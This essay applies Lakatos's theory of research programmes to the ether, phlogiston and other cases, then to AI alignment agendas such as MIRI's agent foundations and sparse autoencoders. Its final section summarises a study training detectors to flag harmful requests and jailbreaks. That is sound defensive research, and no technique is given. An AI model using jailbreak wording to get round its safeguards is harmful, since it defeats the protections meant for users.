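Lakatos's verdict that Bohr's programme was defeated depends on what one takes its hard core to be. Wave mechanics abolished definite orbits but kept fixed energy levels and light emitted in jumps between them. Werner Heisenberg, who had worked with Bohr in Copenhagen, reached an equivalent theory in 1925 by developing Bohr's own methods. Someone who says that Copernicus's programme survived Kepler's ellipses could also say that Bohr's programme recovered in 1925. Lakatos's verdict seems better, because Bohr's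 supporters did all their calculations with orbits, but the evidence is not decisive. Either way, the programme degenerated for so few years that hardly anyone had to choose between staying with it and abandoning it.

### The ether after Michelson and Morley

Fresnel's ether stays at rest while the Earth moves through it, so an ether wind should blow past the Earth at about 30 kilometres a second, the Earth's orbital speed. Albert Michelson, an American physicist, built an instrument to detect it. A half-silvered mirror splits a beam of light and sends the halves along two arms at right angles. Mirrors send them back, and they form bright and dark bands where they meet.

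Let *L* be the length of each arm, *v* the speed of the wind and *c* the speed of light. Along the wind, light takes *L*/(*c* − *v*) one way and *L*/(*c* + *v*) the other, a total of (2*L*/*c*) ÷ (1 − *v*²/*c*²). Across the wind, the round trip takes (2*L*/*c*) ÷ √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), which is shorter by about *Lv*²/*c*³. Turning the instrument through a right angle exchanges the arms, so for light of wavelength λ the bands should shift by 2*Lv*²/(λ*c*²) of the distance between them. In the 1887 version, which Michelson built with Edward Morley, mirrors folded an 11-metre path into each arm. With sodium light, the expected shift was about 0.4 of the distance between bands. They reported that the actual shift was certainly less than a twentieth of this and probably less than a fortieth.

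In 1889 the Irish physicist George FitzGerald suggested that bodies change their size as they move through the ether, and in 1892 the Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz independently proposed the same. If bodies shrink along their direction of motion by *v*²/2*c*², or five parts in a billion, the two journeys take the same time and the bands do not shift. This would shorten the whole Earth by about 6 centimetres. Brown points out in *The origins of length contraction* that Lorentz allowed in 1895 that bodies might instead widen, or both shrink and widen, because the experiment fixes only the ratio of length to width.

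Popper made the contraction hypothesis the textbook example of an ad hoc hypothesis because he thought it could not be independently tested. Lakatos replied that Popper had his facts wrong. If motion squeezes a block of glass in one direction, the glass should split light slightly, as Iceland spar does. Lord Rayleigh and DeWitt Brace looked for this effect in the early 1900s and found nothing. FitzGerald's version was thus ad hoc₂ rather than ad hoc₁ on Lakatos's classification.

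The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed to another test. If the two arms differ in length, shrinking alone does not fully cancel the wind's effect. It leaves a time difference of (2/*c*) times the difference in length, divided by √(1 − *v*²/*c*²), which should vary with the Earth's speed through the ether. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike looked for this variation in 1932 and found none. Other philosophers doubt that so small an effect could have tested shrinking separately from the rest of the theory.

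Brown shows that the hypothesis was also not arbitrary. Oliver Heaviside had calculated in 1888 that motion distorts the electric field of a charge. FitzGerald thought it "not improbable" that motion affects the forces holding a solid together in the same way, so that a moving solid would settle into a different shape. Lorentz made a similar argument and calculated that the shrinking would be the right amount if molecular forces change exactly as electric ones do, but he thought this too bold to assume. Physicists were unimpressed at first. FitzGerald wrote in 1894 that people had "rather laughed at" him, and one who heard him in Cambridge that year later recalled thinking it "the brilliant baseless guess of an Irish genius".

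In 1915 Lorentz admitted to Einstein that he had reached the hypothesis shortly before he found the argument from forces. He regretted not having stressed the argument from the start, because the idea would then have looked less contrived. This order of discovery does not make the hypothesis ad hoc₃, because a change of shape caused by forces acting through the ether fits well with Lorentz's plan to explain the behaviour of matter by such forces.

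The programme's main trouble was a further assumption Lorentz needed to explain why every new attempt to detect the ether wind failed. According to Janssen (2002), in *Reconsidering a Scientific Revolution*, Lorentz had already proved in the 1890s that the laws of the electromagnetic field have a certain symmetry, which hides motion through the ether from many experiments. To hide it from all of them, he had to suppose in effect that the laws of matter share this symmetry, which his theory left as an unexplained coincidence. In Einstein's special relativity of 1905, all physical laws have the symmetry because it belongs to space and time.

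Lorentz's finished theory made the same predictions as Einstein's special relativity, so no experiment could favour one over the other. Lakatos did not count such an equivalence as a recovery. Einstein's programme went on to produce a theory of gravity that predicted how much the Sun bends starlight. Lorentz continued to believe in the ether until he died in 1928.

Michelson also kept his ether, and Lakatos considered his experiments of 1881 to 1935 a fine example of degeneration. In 1881 Michelson announced that he had disproved Fresnel's stationary ether, but Lorentz later showed that he had mistakenly doubled the expected effect. In 1897 he looked for a wind that increases with height, as George Stokes's rival theory of a dragged ether required, and found none. He then went back to Fresnel's theory and accepted that bodies shrink as they move through the ether. Lakatos thought contradictory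 results were typical of a false theory, and he included Michelson's 1925 experiment with Henry Gale, which seemed to show an ether wind. This is a poor example, because Michelson and Gale had measured the Earth's rotation, and relativity predicts the same result.

The ether had also been part of the hard core of the wave theory of light, and physicists gave it up while keeping the equations of the waves. On a strict reading, then, the programme that recovered in 1818 ended after 1905. Lakatos did not rule out another return, and cited Paul Dirac's 1951 remark that there were good reasons to postulate an ether again. No ether programme has produced a confirmed novel prediction since.

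### Phlogiston

For most of the eighteenth century, chemists thought that things burn by releasing a substance called phlogiston. Allchin's *Phlogiston After Oxygen* describes how the theory also covered metals. In this theory, heating a metal drove off its phlogiston and left a powder, the calx, now called an oxide. Heating the calx with charcoal, which was thought to be rich in phlogiston, turned it back into metal. The theory correctly linked burning with the smelting of ores.

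The best-known difficulty for the phlogiston theory is that a calx weighs more than the metal it came from. In the 1770s, Antoine Lavoisier explained this by saying that the metal takes up a gas from the air, which he named oxygen. Most defenders of phlogiston accepted that the metal took something up, but held that it also lost phlogiston.

Musgrave's *Why did oxygen supplant phlogiston?* (2010, first printed in 1976) applies Lakatos's standard to the contest between the two theories. On his account, phlogiston was progressive until 1783. That year the English chemist Joseph Priestley, who thought "inflammable air" (hydrogen) was phlogiston itself, predicted that it would turn calx back into metal. When he heated red lead calx in the gas with a large burning lens, the calx became lead and the gas disappeared.

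Lavoisier then explained Priestley's success without phlogiston. Henry Cavendish had just found that hydrogen and oxygen explode to form water, so Lavoisier reasoned that the hydrogen in Priestley's vessel had combined with oxygen from the calx, and that the resulting water must have gone unnoticed. In modern figures, 100 grams of red lead lose 9.3 grams of oxygen and produce 10.5 grams of water. Priestley had collected his gas over water, so he could hardly have noticed the extra. When he repeated the experiment over mercury, he found the water. Musgrave argues that after this, phlogiston's defenders only adjusted their theory to fit other people's findings, so it was rational to abandon it.

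In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Chang calls this the best philosophical account of the episode but still rejects it. In Cavendish's version of the phlogiston theory, hydrogen is water with phlogiston added and oxygen is water with phlogiston removed. This version works, though it sounds desperate. If phlogiston weighs nothing, 2 grams of hydrogen and 16 grams of oxygen combine to make 18 grams of plain water, which is the right amount. A metal heated in oxygen gives its phlogiston to the oxygen, which becomes water, and the metal gains weight by absorbing that water. Hydrogen reverses the process and leaves metal and water, as Priestley found.

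Musgrave credits Lavoisier with successfully predicting that iron filings in water would rust and give off hydrogen. Chang answers that Cavendish's theory implies this as well, since the iron would give its phlogiston to the water and turn some of the water into hydrogen. Lavoisier also did not predict that burning hydrogen makes water. He thought that oxygen produces acids, and he burned hydrogen in 1777 and again in 1781–82 hoping to find one. When Cavendish found water instead, Lavoisier changed his account to fit this result.

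Lavoisier's programme did not do well afterwards either. He expected chemists to extract oxygen from muriatic acid, now called hydrochloric acid, which contains none. He held that the heat of a fire comes from a fluid, caloric, stored in oxygen gas, yet gunpowder burns without any gas around it. Chang concludes that the verdict is ambiguous by Lakatos's standard. If he is right, the phlogiston theory may not have been degenerating relative to its rival in the 1780s. But he has shown only that the two programmes did equally well on predictions already made, and Lakatos's standard also depends on what a programme does next. Cavendish's version reproduced Lavoisier's results after Lavoisier had them, and there is no sign that anyone used it to find something new.

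Chemists moved from phlogiston to Lavoisier's theory more slowly than is usually said. Chang lists 24 people who resisted Lavoisier in some way. He calls only 11 of them die-hards, and two of those, Torbern Bergman and Carl Wilhelm Scheele, died before Lavoisier's textbook came out in 1789. The other 13 either looked for a compromise or had their own objections to Lavoisier. Allchin found that many of the compromisers used oxygen to explain weights and phlogiston to explain what we would now call energy.

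In *Is Water H₂O?* (2012), Chang argues that chemists abandoned phlogiston too early, and that keeping it might have led them sooner to chemical energy and the electron. The comparison between phlogiston and electrons has some merit, since a metal does lose electrons when it forms an oxide. Kusch (2015), in *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution*, summarises the book's wider argument that science makes better progress if it keeps several incompatible systems going in the same field.

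This claim is about a history that did not happen, and the evidence we have is against it. Some chemists kept using phlogiston to account for what we now call energy through the 1790s, and nothing new seems to have come of it. Physicists reached the conservation of energy in the 1840s largely through work on heat, engines and living bodies, and the electron in the 1890s through experiments on electric currents in thin gases. Phlogiston resembles the electron about as much as Prout's first matter resembles the proton. But keeping a few phlogistonists at work would have taken very little away from the rest of chemistry, and that is a better reason for Chang's pluralism than the discoveries they might have made.

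### How often do programmes recover?

The famous recoveries show that a degenerating programme can succeed, but not how likely it is to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 programmes degenerate and 5 of them recover, while 15 other programmes succeed without ever degenerating. A quarter of the 20 successful programmes had then degenerated at some point. A historian who studies only successful theories will correctly report that many of them went through a bad period. But a scientist working in a degenerating programme needs to know what share of such programmes recover, which here is 5 per cent.

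The two figures can move in opposite directions, as more invented numbers show.

| Programmes that degenerate | Of these, recover | Succeed without degenerating | Successes that once degenerated | Chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 15 | 25% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 15 | 40% | 1% |
| 10 | 5 | 15 | 25% | 50% |

Past trouble is more common among the successes in the second row than in the first, yet a programme in trouble is a fifth as likely to succeed. The first and third rows differ only in the number of failures, so reading about successes alone, however many, would not tell them apart.

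Adding Bohr's programme, the ether and phlogiston to the list does not solve this problem, because these failures are famous for having lost to celebrated theories. In the case studies that Lakatos's followers published in 1976, phlogiston and Lorentz's theory appear only alongside the rivals that beat them. Most failed programmes were probably forgotten in old journals, like the search for a planet in Lakatos's story of an imaginary astronomer.

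Nobody seems to have estimated how often degenerating programmes recover. Historians would need to list programmes without regard to how they ended, for instance by including every line of theoretical work discussed in the main physics journals of 1860. They would have to judge which were degenerating from what people had published by then, since hindsight would change their judgement. They would also need a rule for deciding when a programme is still the same one. Bohr's atom counts as a failure or a recovery depending on how its hard core is interpreted, and the wave theory of light counts as a recovery in 1818 but a failure after 1905.

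The count also depends on how long a programme is given to recover. The kinetic theory recovered about 25 years after it slowed down, but the discovery of isotopes came 53 years after Stas published against Prout, so a fifty-year limit would exclude the recovery of Prout's hypothesis. Without a limit, no programme ever counts as a failure. The count would be imprecise even if historians agreed on everything else. Five recoveries among 100 programmes, treated as a random sample, would be compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 11 per cent.

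The recovery rate would also depend on how many people stayed. Suppose that in the first example everyone had deserted 60 of the 100 programmes at once, and all 5 recoveries came from the other 40. The rate among programmes that somebody kept working on would then be 12.5 per cent. The deserted 60 cannot be assumed to have had the same chance of recovery, because scientists presumably stay with the programmes that look most likely to recover. Chang argues that one of the deserted programmes deserved better, and counting recoveries cannot show whether it did.

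## What the recoveries show about when to give up

Someone deciding whether to abandon a struggling programme needs to know what kind of trouble earlier programmes recovered from and how they recovered. The four recoveries differ on both points.

| Case | One programme throughout? | Degenerating? | What brought it back | Who kept it going |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prout's hypothesis | Doubtful: supporters changed the unit, and Soddy worked in another programme | Yes, from 1860 to 1910, though no rival superseded it | The discovery of isotopes, in research on radioactivity | A few chemists, such as Marignac and Crookes |
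| Heliocentrism | Not from Aristarchus to Copernicus; yes from Copernicus to Kepler, if keeping the hard core is enough | No: from 1543 to 1610 it was a young programme | Kepler's ellipses, based on Tycho's observations, and Galileo's telescope | About fifteen Copernicans in Tycho's time |
| Kinetic theory of gases | Yes, from Clausius to Perrin, but Democritus and Dalton had different theories | Nearly, from about 1880 to 1905 | Einstein's prediction about Brownian motion and Perrin's measurements | A handful of theorists, above all Boltzmann |
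| Wave theory of light | Doubtful: Huygens, Euler and Fresnel shared an idea but not a plan | Dormant for most of the eighteenth century | Fresnel's calculations and measurements | Euler's followers in Germany until about 1795, then Young |

The argument for patience needs a programme that succeeds, declines and then recovers through its supporters' work, and only the kinetic theory fits that pattern. Its decline may have been short, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dates its success from 1860 until at least 1885, about twenty years before Einstein's paper. Prout's hypothesis declined for longer, but its supporters did not end the decline. Heliocentrism and the wave theory had no earlier success to decline from.

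In all four cases, the idea that succeeded was a modified version of the original, and defending the original unchanged would not have been enough. Kepler gave up steady circular motion, Boltzmann gave up the certainty of the second law of thermodynamics, and Fresnel gave up the analogy between light and sound. Prout's whole-number atomic weights turned out to hold only approximately, and only for single isotopes.

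### Help from other fields

Soddy explained the fractional atomic weights while studying radioactive decay, so the rescue of Prout's hypothesis came entirely from work begun for another reason. Heliocentrism recovered partly through such work. Kepler was a convinced Copernican, but he needed the observations of Tycho, who believed that the Earth stands still, and Galileo improved the telescope, which Dutch spectacle makers had invented.

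In the other two cases, people working on the theory did the decisive work, though they used what others had found. The botanist Brown was looking at pollen when he noticed the motion that Einstein later explained. Young calculated wavelengths from rings that Newton had measured, and Malus, who believed light was made of particles, discovered the rule for polarised light that Fresnel's theory explained.

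Einstein and Fresnel were also newcomers who had not defended their theories through the bad years. The older defenders helped only if they left work that a newcomer could use. Boltzmann helped Einstein, who had studied his *Lectures on Gas Theory*. Young's papers were in print, but Fresnel rediscovered interference without reading them. Waterston could not have helped anyone, because the Royal Society had his only manuscript.

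On this evidence, people who stay with a declining programme do the most good by writing it up clearly and following work in neighbouring fields. Maxwell's remark about diffusion pointed to a better method than chemical purification, but Prout's supporters missed it.

### Feyerabend's objection

Lakatos had argued against Popper that scientists would have lost their best theories if they had dropped every refuted one, so they should give a programme time to develop. Feyerabend turned this argument against Lakatos. If there is no time limit, the standard never gives anyone a reason to stop, because what looks like degeneration may be the start of a long advance. If there is a limit, some programmes will recover just after it, as Prout's hypothesis would have done under a limit of fifty years. Feyerabend asked, "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" He concluded that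 Lakatos's standards were a "verbal ornament", left over from a time when people thought a few simple rules could run science.

He proved less than he claimed. Scientists who follow any rule for giving up will sometimes abandon a programme too early, but some rules lead to this mistake far more often than others. Popper's rule, taken strictly, leads to it constantly, because nearly every theory conflicts with some observation from the beginning. A fifty-year limit would lead to it only occasionally. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many programmes recover late, which nobody has estimated, and on what else their supporters could be doing.

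### Kuhn's two readings

Lakatos quoted a sentence in which Kuhn said that Lakatos must supply "criteria which can be used at the time" to tell a degenerating programme from a progressive one, or else he has told us nothing. Lakatos left out Kuhn's condition that this followed only if Lakatos was listing decisions that scientists have to make and had yet to give the procedures for making them. Kuhn preferred a weaker reading, on which Lakatos was saying that scientists have a duty to ask whether their programme is progressive and to accept the consequences of the answer. Kuhn thought that a field whose members felt this duty would develop differently from one whose members did not.

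The history of the kinetic theory suggests that Lakatos's criteria for degeneration are easier to use than Kuhn feared, because they concern a programme's past, which scientists can usually see. When Planck complained in the 1890s that the theory was producing no new results, he was nearly right about its recent record, though he would have been wrong if he had meant this as a forecast. Anyone who read the chemical journals could have made a similar judgement about Prout's hypothesis in 1890.

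Scientists cannot always tell at the time whether a programme is progressing or degenerating, and neither could Lakatos. Some radioactive nuclei emit electrons that carry less energy than the nuclei lose. In 1930 the physicist Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle, now called the neutrino, carries off the rest, and Enrico Fermi built a theory on this idea in 1933–4. Early measurements contradicted Fermi's theory because the best available source of such electrons was a special case, as physicists later found. Lakatos thought it "very doubtful" whether the programme was progressive or degenerating between 1936 and 1950. Physicists detected the neutrino in 1956, but when he published this in 1970 he still found the verdict on the later years unclear. A probability calculation, such as Howson and Urbach's for Prout's hypothesis, does give an answer at the time, but it depends on how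 far one trusts the measurements.

Kuhn did not want a rule that every scientist would apply in the same way, because they would then all make the same choice, and sometimes it would be wrong. People who share values but weigh them differently will divide between programmes, and Kuhn asked how else a scientific group could "hedge its bets". In a footnote he imagined calculating a probability and assigning a fixed fraction of the profession to each theory, an idea he thought absurd.

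A funding body does something similar whenever it divides a budget, and an invented example can show when such hedging is worthwhile. Suppose that over ten years each person in a progressive programme has a 5 per cent chance of making a breakthrough, each person in a declining one has a 1 per cent chance, and a first breakthrough is worth the same in either. If people succeed independently, the chance that at least one of *n* people succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ in the progressive programme and 1 − 0.99ⁿ in the declining one.

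In a field of 100 people, moving five of them to the declining programme lowers the progressive programme's chance of success from 99.4 to 99.2 per cent and gives the declining one a 4.9 per cent chance. In a field of ten, moving five lowers the progressive programme's chance from 40 to 23 per cent for the same gain. With these figures, the gain from moving even one person is smaller than the loss until the field has 33 members. Loyalists are therefore easier to justify in a large field than in a small one. Lakatos also saw some merit in at least a few people staying with an old programme, because their work shows how much its successor has to explain.

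### Lakatos's reply

Alan Musgrave, a philosopher who worked with Lakatos, asked in a letter when a historian should stop treating dogmatic loyalty to a programme as rational and start looking for a psychological or social cause.

Lakatos answered all three critics in 1971. In his view, a scientist can rationally stay loyal to a declining programme even after a rival has overtaken it, provided that they do not deny its poor record or deceive themselves about the risk. He can therefore answer Musgrave without setting a time limit, because loyalty becomes irrational when the scientist misstates the record, however long the loyalty has lasted.

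The honesty rule is easy to apply to the four cases. Marignac admitted that his own results were on average no closer to Prout's numbers than Stas's, and Maxwell announced the conflict over specific heats in his first paper on gases. Prout broke the rule, since by Lakatos's own account he denied that there were any anomalies. Honest reports showed later scientists where the difficulties were, but honesty did not decide which programmes recovered.

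Lakatos then added a much harsher rule for institutions. He wrote that editors should refuse papers from scientists who persist with a degenerating programme, and research foundations should refuse them money, so these scientists could mostly continue only in private. He expected their papers to contain little except solemn restatements of the old position and ad hoc changes of wording to absorb contrary evidence. He admitted that people would disagree about particular decisions, and he wanted appeals to be possible. He compared the decision-makers to a jury, which follows a judge's directions but must also use common sense.

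Lakatos also accused Feyerabend and Kuhn of confusing the appraisal of a programme with advice about what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this did not settle the dispute. If foundations stop funding degenerating programmes, they will end some that would have recovered, which is the mistake Lakatos blamed on Popper. If philosophers only appraise, they are like police who may call people criminals but never arrest anyone, which is hardly different from anarchy. The encyclopedia says Lakatos chose to appraise and declined to advise grant-giving agencies, but his 1971 reply plainly does advise them. He is therefore open to both objections, because he gives individual scientists no guidance except to be honest and gives institutions a rule that could end a programme before it recovers.

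Among Lakatos's followers, Worrall agreed with him that a theory of method doesn't give scientists advice, but Musgrave argued that it does. The article *Musgrave's “Appraisals and Advice”* examines Musgrave's argument. Musgrave (1976), in *Method or Madness?*, also tried to answer Feyerabend on Lakatos's behalf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Musgrave co-wrote, still calls the problem open. It adds that Feyerabend sent Lakatos successive drafts of his argument over six years, and that Lakatos's surviving letters contain comic threats to demolish him but no counterargument.

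### Would the funding rule have stopped the recoveries?

Lakatos's rule would have done no harm in Prout's case. Soddy's research on radioactivity was making rapid progress, so a foundation that followed the rule would have funded it.

For heliocentrism, the danger was that funders would abandon the rival Earth-centred programme. Lakatos's protection for young programmes should cover the early Copernicans, though funders might have disagreed. Schindler's *Beyond footnotes* counts the Copernican programme as degenerating for a hundred years by Lakatos's own criteria. But the early Copernicans received little money as Copernicans. The Danish crown paid for Tycho's observatory, and the emperor Rudolf II employed Kepler in Prague, partly to turn Tycho's observations into tables. On Lakatos's account, the Earth-centred programme was the degenerating one. A strict funder would therefore have refused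 money to Tycho, and Kepler would have had no accurate positions for Mars.

Lakatos's rule could have done the most damage to the kinetic theory, though not by cutting off money, since Boltzmann lived on a professor's salary and Einstein was examining patents in Bern in 1905. In 1896 Boltzmann defended the theory in print against Zermelo by arguing that entropy almost always increases, but nobody could then test any new prediction from this argument. An editor who applied the rule could easily have taken the argument for a change of wording that absorbed a difficulty, and rejected it. Einstein's theory of Brownian motion depends on the same statistical view of heat. Once Einstein had published his prediction, the rule would have allowed money for Perrin's experiments, because Lakatos thought scientists can see at once whether a new version of a programme predicts something new, even if confirmation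 takes years.

Fresnel submitted his work on the wave theory to a Paris Academy prize competition. The judges had to assess his calculations and measurements, so the theory's weak record over the previous century did not count against him.

This points to an ambiguity in Lakatos's rule for editors. It could mean refusing only papers that restate an old position or explain facts after the event, which good referees do anyway and which would not have excluded Fresnel's or Einstein's papers. But if it means refusing everything from a programme with a bad record, editors would also refuse the paper that begins its recovery. Lakatos's description of what papers from such programmes contain "in general" suggests that he was thinking of typical papers and did not consider the exception.

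A foundation cannot use the milder version, because it has to decide before the paper is written and must rely heavily on the programme's record. It can limit the damage from a wrong decision by paying for work that will be useful whichever side is right, such as Tycho's measurements of planetary positions or the atomic weights that Stas measured while refuting Prout.

In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active collaboration, applied Lakatos's standard to a live controversy over why groups differ in average IQ. He compared a programme that explained the differences by environment with one that explained them by heredity, and found the environmental programme to be degenerating. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thirteen years later James Flynn published results from fourteen nations in which people scored much higher than their parents or grandparents had. Genes could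 not have changed enough in that time to explain the difference. Flynn's finding showed that environment can change scores a great deal, though it does not show what causes any particular difference between groups living at the same time. A foundation that had acted on Urbach's verdict would have refused money to the programme that Flynn's results later strengthened.

### Can chosen cases support a rule?

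Lakatos thought that philosophers should test their theories of scientific method against history. In what Schindler reconstructs as the most promising version of this idea, one theory of method is better than another if more of scientists' past decisions count as rational by its standards. For example, nineteenth-century astronomers kept Newton's theory although Mercury strayed from its predicted path, which looks dogmatic on a strict reading of Popper but sensible on Lakatos's account. No theory of method will make every decision rational, because scientists are not always rational.

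The astronomers' behaviour is also sensible on Kuhn's account, because scientists who stopped for every anomaly would get little done. Schindler finds no historical fact that Lakatos explains as rational but Kuhn does not. The episodes are therefore evidence against abandoning a theory at its first refutation, but not evidence for Lakatos's standards over Kuhn's looser ones.

The philosopher Joseph Pitt poses a more general dilemma. If philosophers pick a case because it illustrates a claim, the case hardly supports the claim. If they start from the case, they cannot generalise from one example, or even from two or three. Schindler answers that referees and rival philosophers will usually notice when someone picks cases to suit a conclusion, and that few philosophers claim their conclusions hold everywhere. He also argues that repeated work on a single case can produce progress. Carl Hempel,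 Peter Lipton and Raphael Scholl each gave a different account of how the physician Ignaz Semmelweis traced childbed fever to its cause, and each account had to fit the details better than the one before.

The same has happened with the cases here. Worrall's essay makes it hard to still claim that Young had refuted the particle theory, and Chang's work on phlogiston makes Musgrave's verdict less secure. Such criticism can correct the account of an episode, but it cannot remove the bias that comes from choosing the famous recoveries because they ended well.

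Historians' theories may also affect how they describe the facts. Katherina Kinzel, whom Schindler discusses, suspects that philosophers who disagree about science will also disagree about what makes a good case study. The first decades of Copernican astronomy support her suspicion. Schindler calls the programme degenerating, while Lakatos and Zahar called it progressive from the start, and it also fits Lakatos's description of a young programme that has yet to prove itself. Philosophers accept the same dates and observations but reach different verdicts because they disagree about whether a well-known fact can count as a prediction and whether a programme can degenerate before it has succeeded. We have to settle those questions before the case can support any rule, but they are part of what the case was supposed to test.

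In case studies published in 1976, Lakatos's followers found that the winning programmes had kept predicting new facts, while the losing ones had only explained those facts afterwards. Feyerabend commented that this, if true, was an interesting sociological law. He objected that the law alone did not show, as they went on to claim, that accepting the winners was rational and that defending the losers any longer would have been irrational. One can fill the gap by assuming that scientists want to discover new facts, and that programmes that have recently predicted some are more likely to predict others. It then makes sense for most scientists to join such programmes. But the second assumption is a claim about frequencies, which a few chosen episodes cannot establish.

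The recovery of the kinetic theory refutes the claim that every programme that produces no results for twenty years is finished. Few scientists hold so strong a view, though. Someone who leaves a declining programme needs to believe only that recovery is unlikely and that other work is more promising. Boltzmann's critics could reasonably have left gas theory for thermodynamics on those grounds in 1895, even though Boltzmann was right about the molecules.

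## Patience with two struggling alignment agendas

Since 2024, researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their developers or users intend, have faced much the same choice as the gas theorists of 1895. Two of the field's agendas, or sustained lines of research, have lost prominent supporters. One is agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents. The other is the attempt to reverse-engineer neural networks, especially with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into separate features. Some of those who stepped back also thought time was short. If AI systems surpass people within a decade, a recovery that takes fifty years will come too late.

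### Agent foundations

Researchers in agent foundations study agents, meaning anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. They want to define notions such as trust and rational choice exactly and prove theorems about them. They hope the theorems will hold for AI systems far more capable than today's, which nobody can yet experiment on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, made agent foundations its main research from 2013.

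One of its problems concerns an agent that can build a successor and that acts only when it can prove, within some system of mathematics, that the act is safe. The successor would follow the same rule. The agent cannot foresee everything the successor will do, so it needs a general guarantee. For each possible act, it must prove the statement "if there is a proof that this act is safe, then the act is safe". But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system can prove a statement of this form only if it can already prove the "then" part. The agent could therefore approve its successor only if it could prove that every possible act is safe, which would make its proofs worthless. It can trust a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but then each generation must use a weaker system than the last.

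Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, described this obstacle with Marcello Herreshoff in 2013. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI found a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. They proved that a reasoner using it learns, in a certain sense, to trust its own later judgements. These are real results, but they yield no predictions that an engineer could check on an existing AI system.

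### Why MIRI stepped back

At the start of 2024, MIRI (2024) published a strategy update that put policy and public communication ahead of research, because MIRI thought the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. The previous autumn, most of its researchers had answered a poll on how long they expected it to take to reach artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at a very wide range of tasks. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6, and one person answered 52.

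In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a different, more engineering-heavy programme. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, described this newer programme, not Agent Foundations, as having "largely failed". MIRI kept its Agent Foundations team at the same size in 2021 and 2022 but did not try to expand it.

The team left at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI's newsletter, Yudkowsky and Soares had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. Lack of money was not the reason, since MIRI expected to end the year with $16 million in reserves, enough for about two years. Its leaders had considered redirecting the team, or keeping it as an independent group with MIRI handling only the money, but decided against both.

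Lisa Thiergart disagreed with MIRI's new order of priorities in a note to the strategy update, saying that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term. She suggested using its experience with agent foundations to support work on safety standards. An employee who commented on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser thought that the team had clearly been worth having at the time, and that many of its ideas had become foundational in discussions of agency.

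Some of the work continued. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he would keep working on what he calls tiling agents, the study of when an agent keeps its safety-relevant properties as it modifies itself. He had been out of work for over a month and was asking readers for donations. The decision process had already taken much of his research time that year, and grant applications and job hunting took more. ALTER Israel (2024), another AI safety organisation, reported that its American sister project had just hired researchers to work on a mathematical theory of agents that learn. In 2025 researchers still published a handful of papers on each of these subjects.

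### An argument from the history of physics

The argument for patience that draws most directly on the history of science came from a reader's comment on MIRI's strategy update. The reader estimated that only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their lack of success was weak evidence that the problem is hopeless. Nineteenth-century physicists had spent decades searching for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, and even Lorentz and Poincaré could not give up the idea. The reader added that "things look confusing and hard until they're not," and that Einstein, Newton and Darwin each made great progress that seemed sudden to everyone else.

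The ether is an odd example to use for patience, since Lorentz was still defending it when he died. The reader seems to see this, because they ask for more people to develop their own angles on the problem and worry about a push towards existing agendas. This is a good argument for funding newcomers, who also did much of the decisive work in the famous recoveries, but it gives little reason to have kept the team that MIRI let go.

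Such breakthroughs are also less sudden than they seem. Newton published the *Principia* about twenty years after his "year of wonders", and Darwin worked on natural selection for about as long before he published the *Origin of Species*. These examples are discouraging for anyone who expects powerful AI in nine years.

Other defenders compare agent foundations with quantum mechanics. They argue that alignment researchers may need abstract mathematics when AI systems become too capable for present intuitions, as physicists did when their intuitions failed at very small scales. Critics answer that physicists could check their mathematics by experiment. The history of the kinetic theory supports the critics, because Boltzmann's mathematics did not persuade Ostwald until Perrin had counted grains suspended in water.

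MIRI itself wrote that if a breakthrough comes, it will probably come "from an unexpected direction", as the explanation of Prout's fractional weights did.

### Reverse-engineering neural networks

A language model turns a text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through many layers of arithmetic to produce a reply. Anyone with a copy of the model can read these numbers, but this doesn't reveal what they mean. Arb Research, which reviews AI safety research every year, describes the aim of reverse engineering as splitting a model into parts, stating exactly what each part computes, and confirming this by intervening on the parts. Doing this might let researchers predict how a model will behave in untested situations.

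A single number in the list usually helps to represent many unrelated things, so researchers look for better units than the numbers themselves. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a list of activations *x*, perhaps a few thousand numbers long, and converts it into a much longer list *f* in which nearly every entry is zero. It then rebuilds an approximation of *x* by adding up fixed directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, each multiplied by its entry in *f*:

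*x̂* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

In a common version, training adjusts the directions and the constant *b* to minimise |*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …). The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt list, the second penalises using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers hoped that each entry, called a latent, would then stand for one recognisable concept, such as a place name or a request for something harmful.

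SAEs became popular in 2023, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 working on them. In March 2025, team members Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test of whether SAEs were useful. They reasoned that a detector built from a few meaningful latents should ignore accidental features of its training examples and therefore work better on unfamiliar ones.

The researchers trained detectors to recognise harmful requests, using 4,046 prompts, and tested them on 3,850 prompts of a different kind. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, wording designed to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse, and the test set used jailbreaks that were not in the training set. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, for example because they asked how many words a dangerous request contained. The researchers compared SAEs with a linear probe, which multiplies each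 activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results.

- Linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts.
- No single latent could separate even the training prompts.
- About 20 latents together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the SAE on chat conversations closed about half of the gap.
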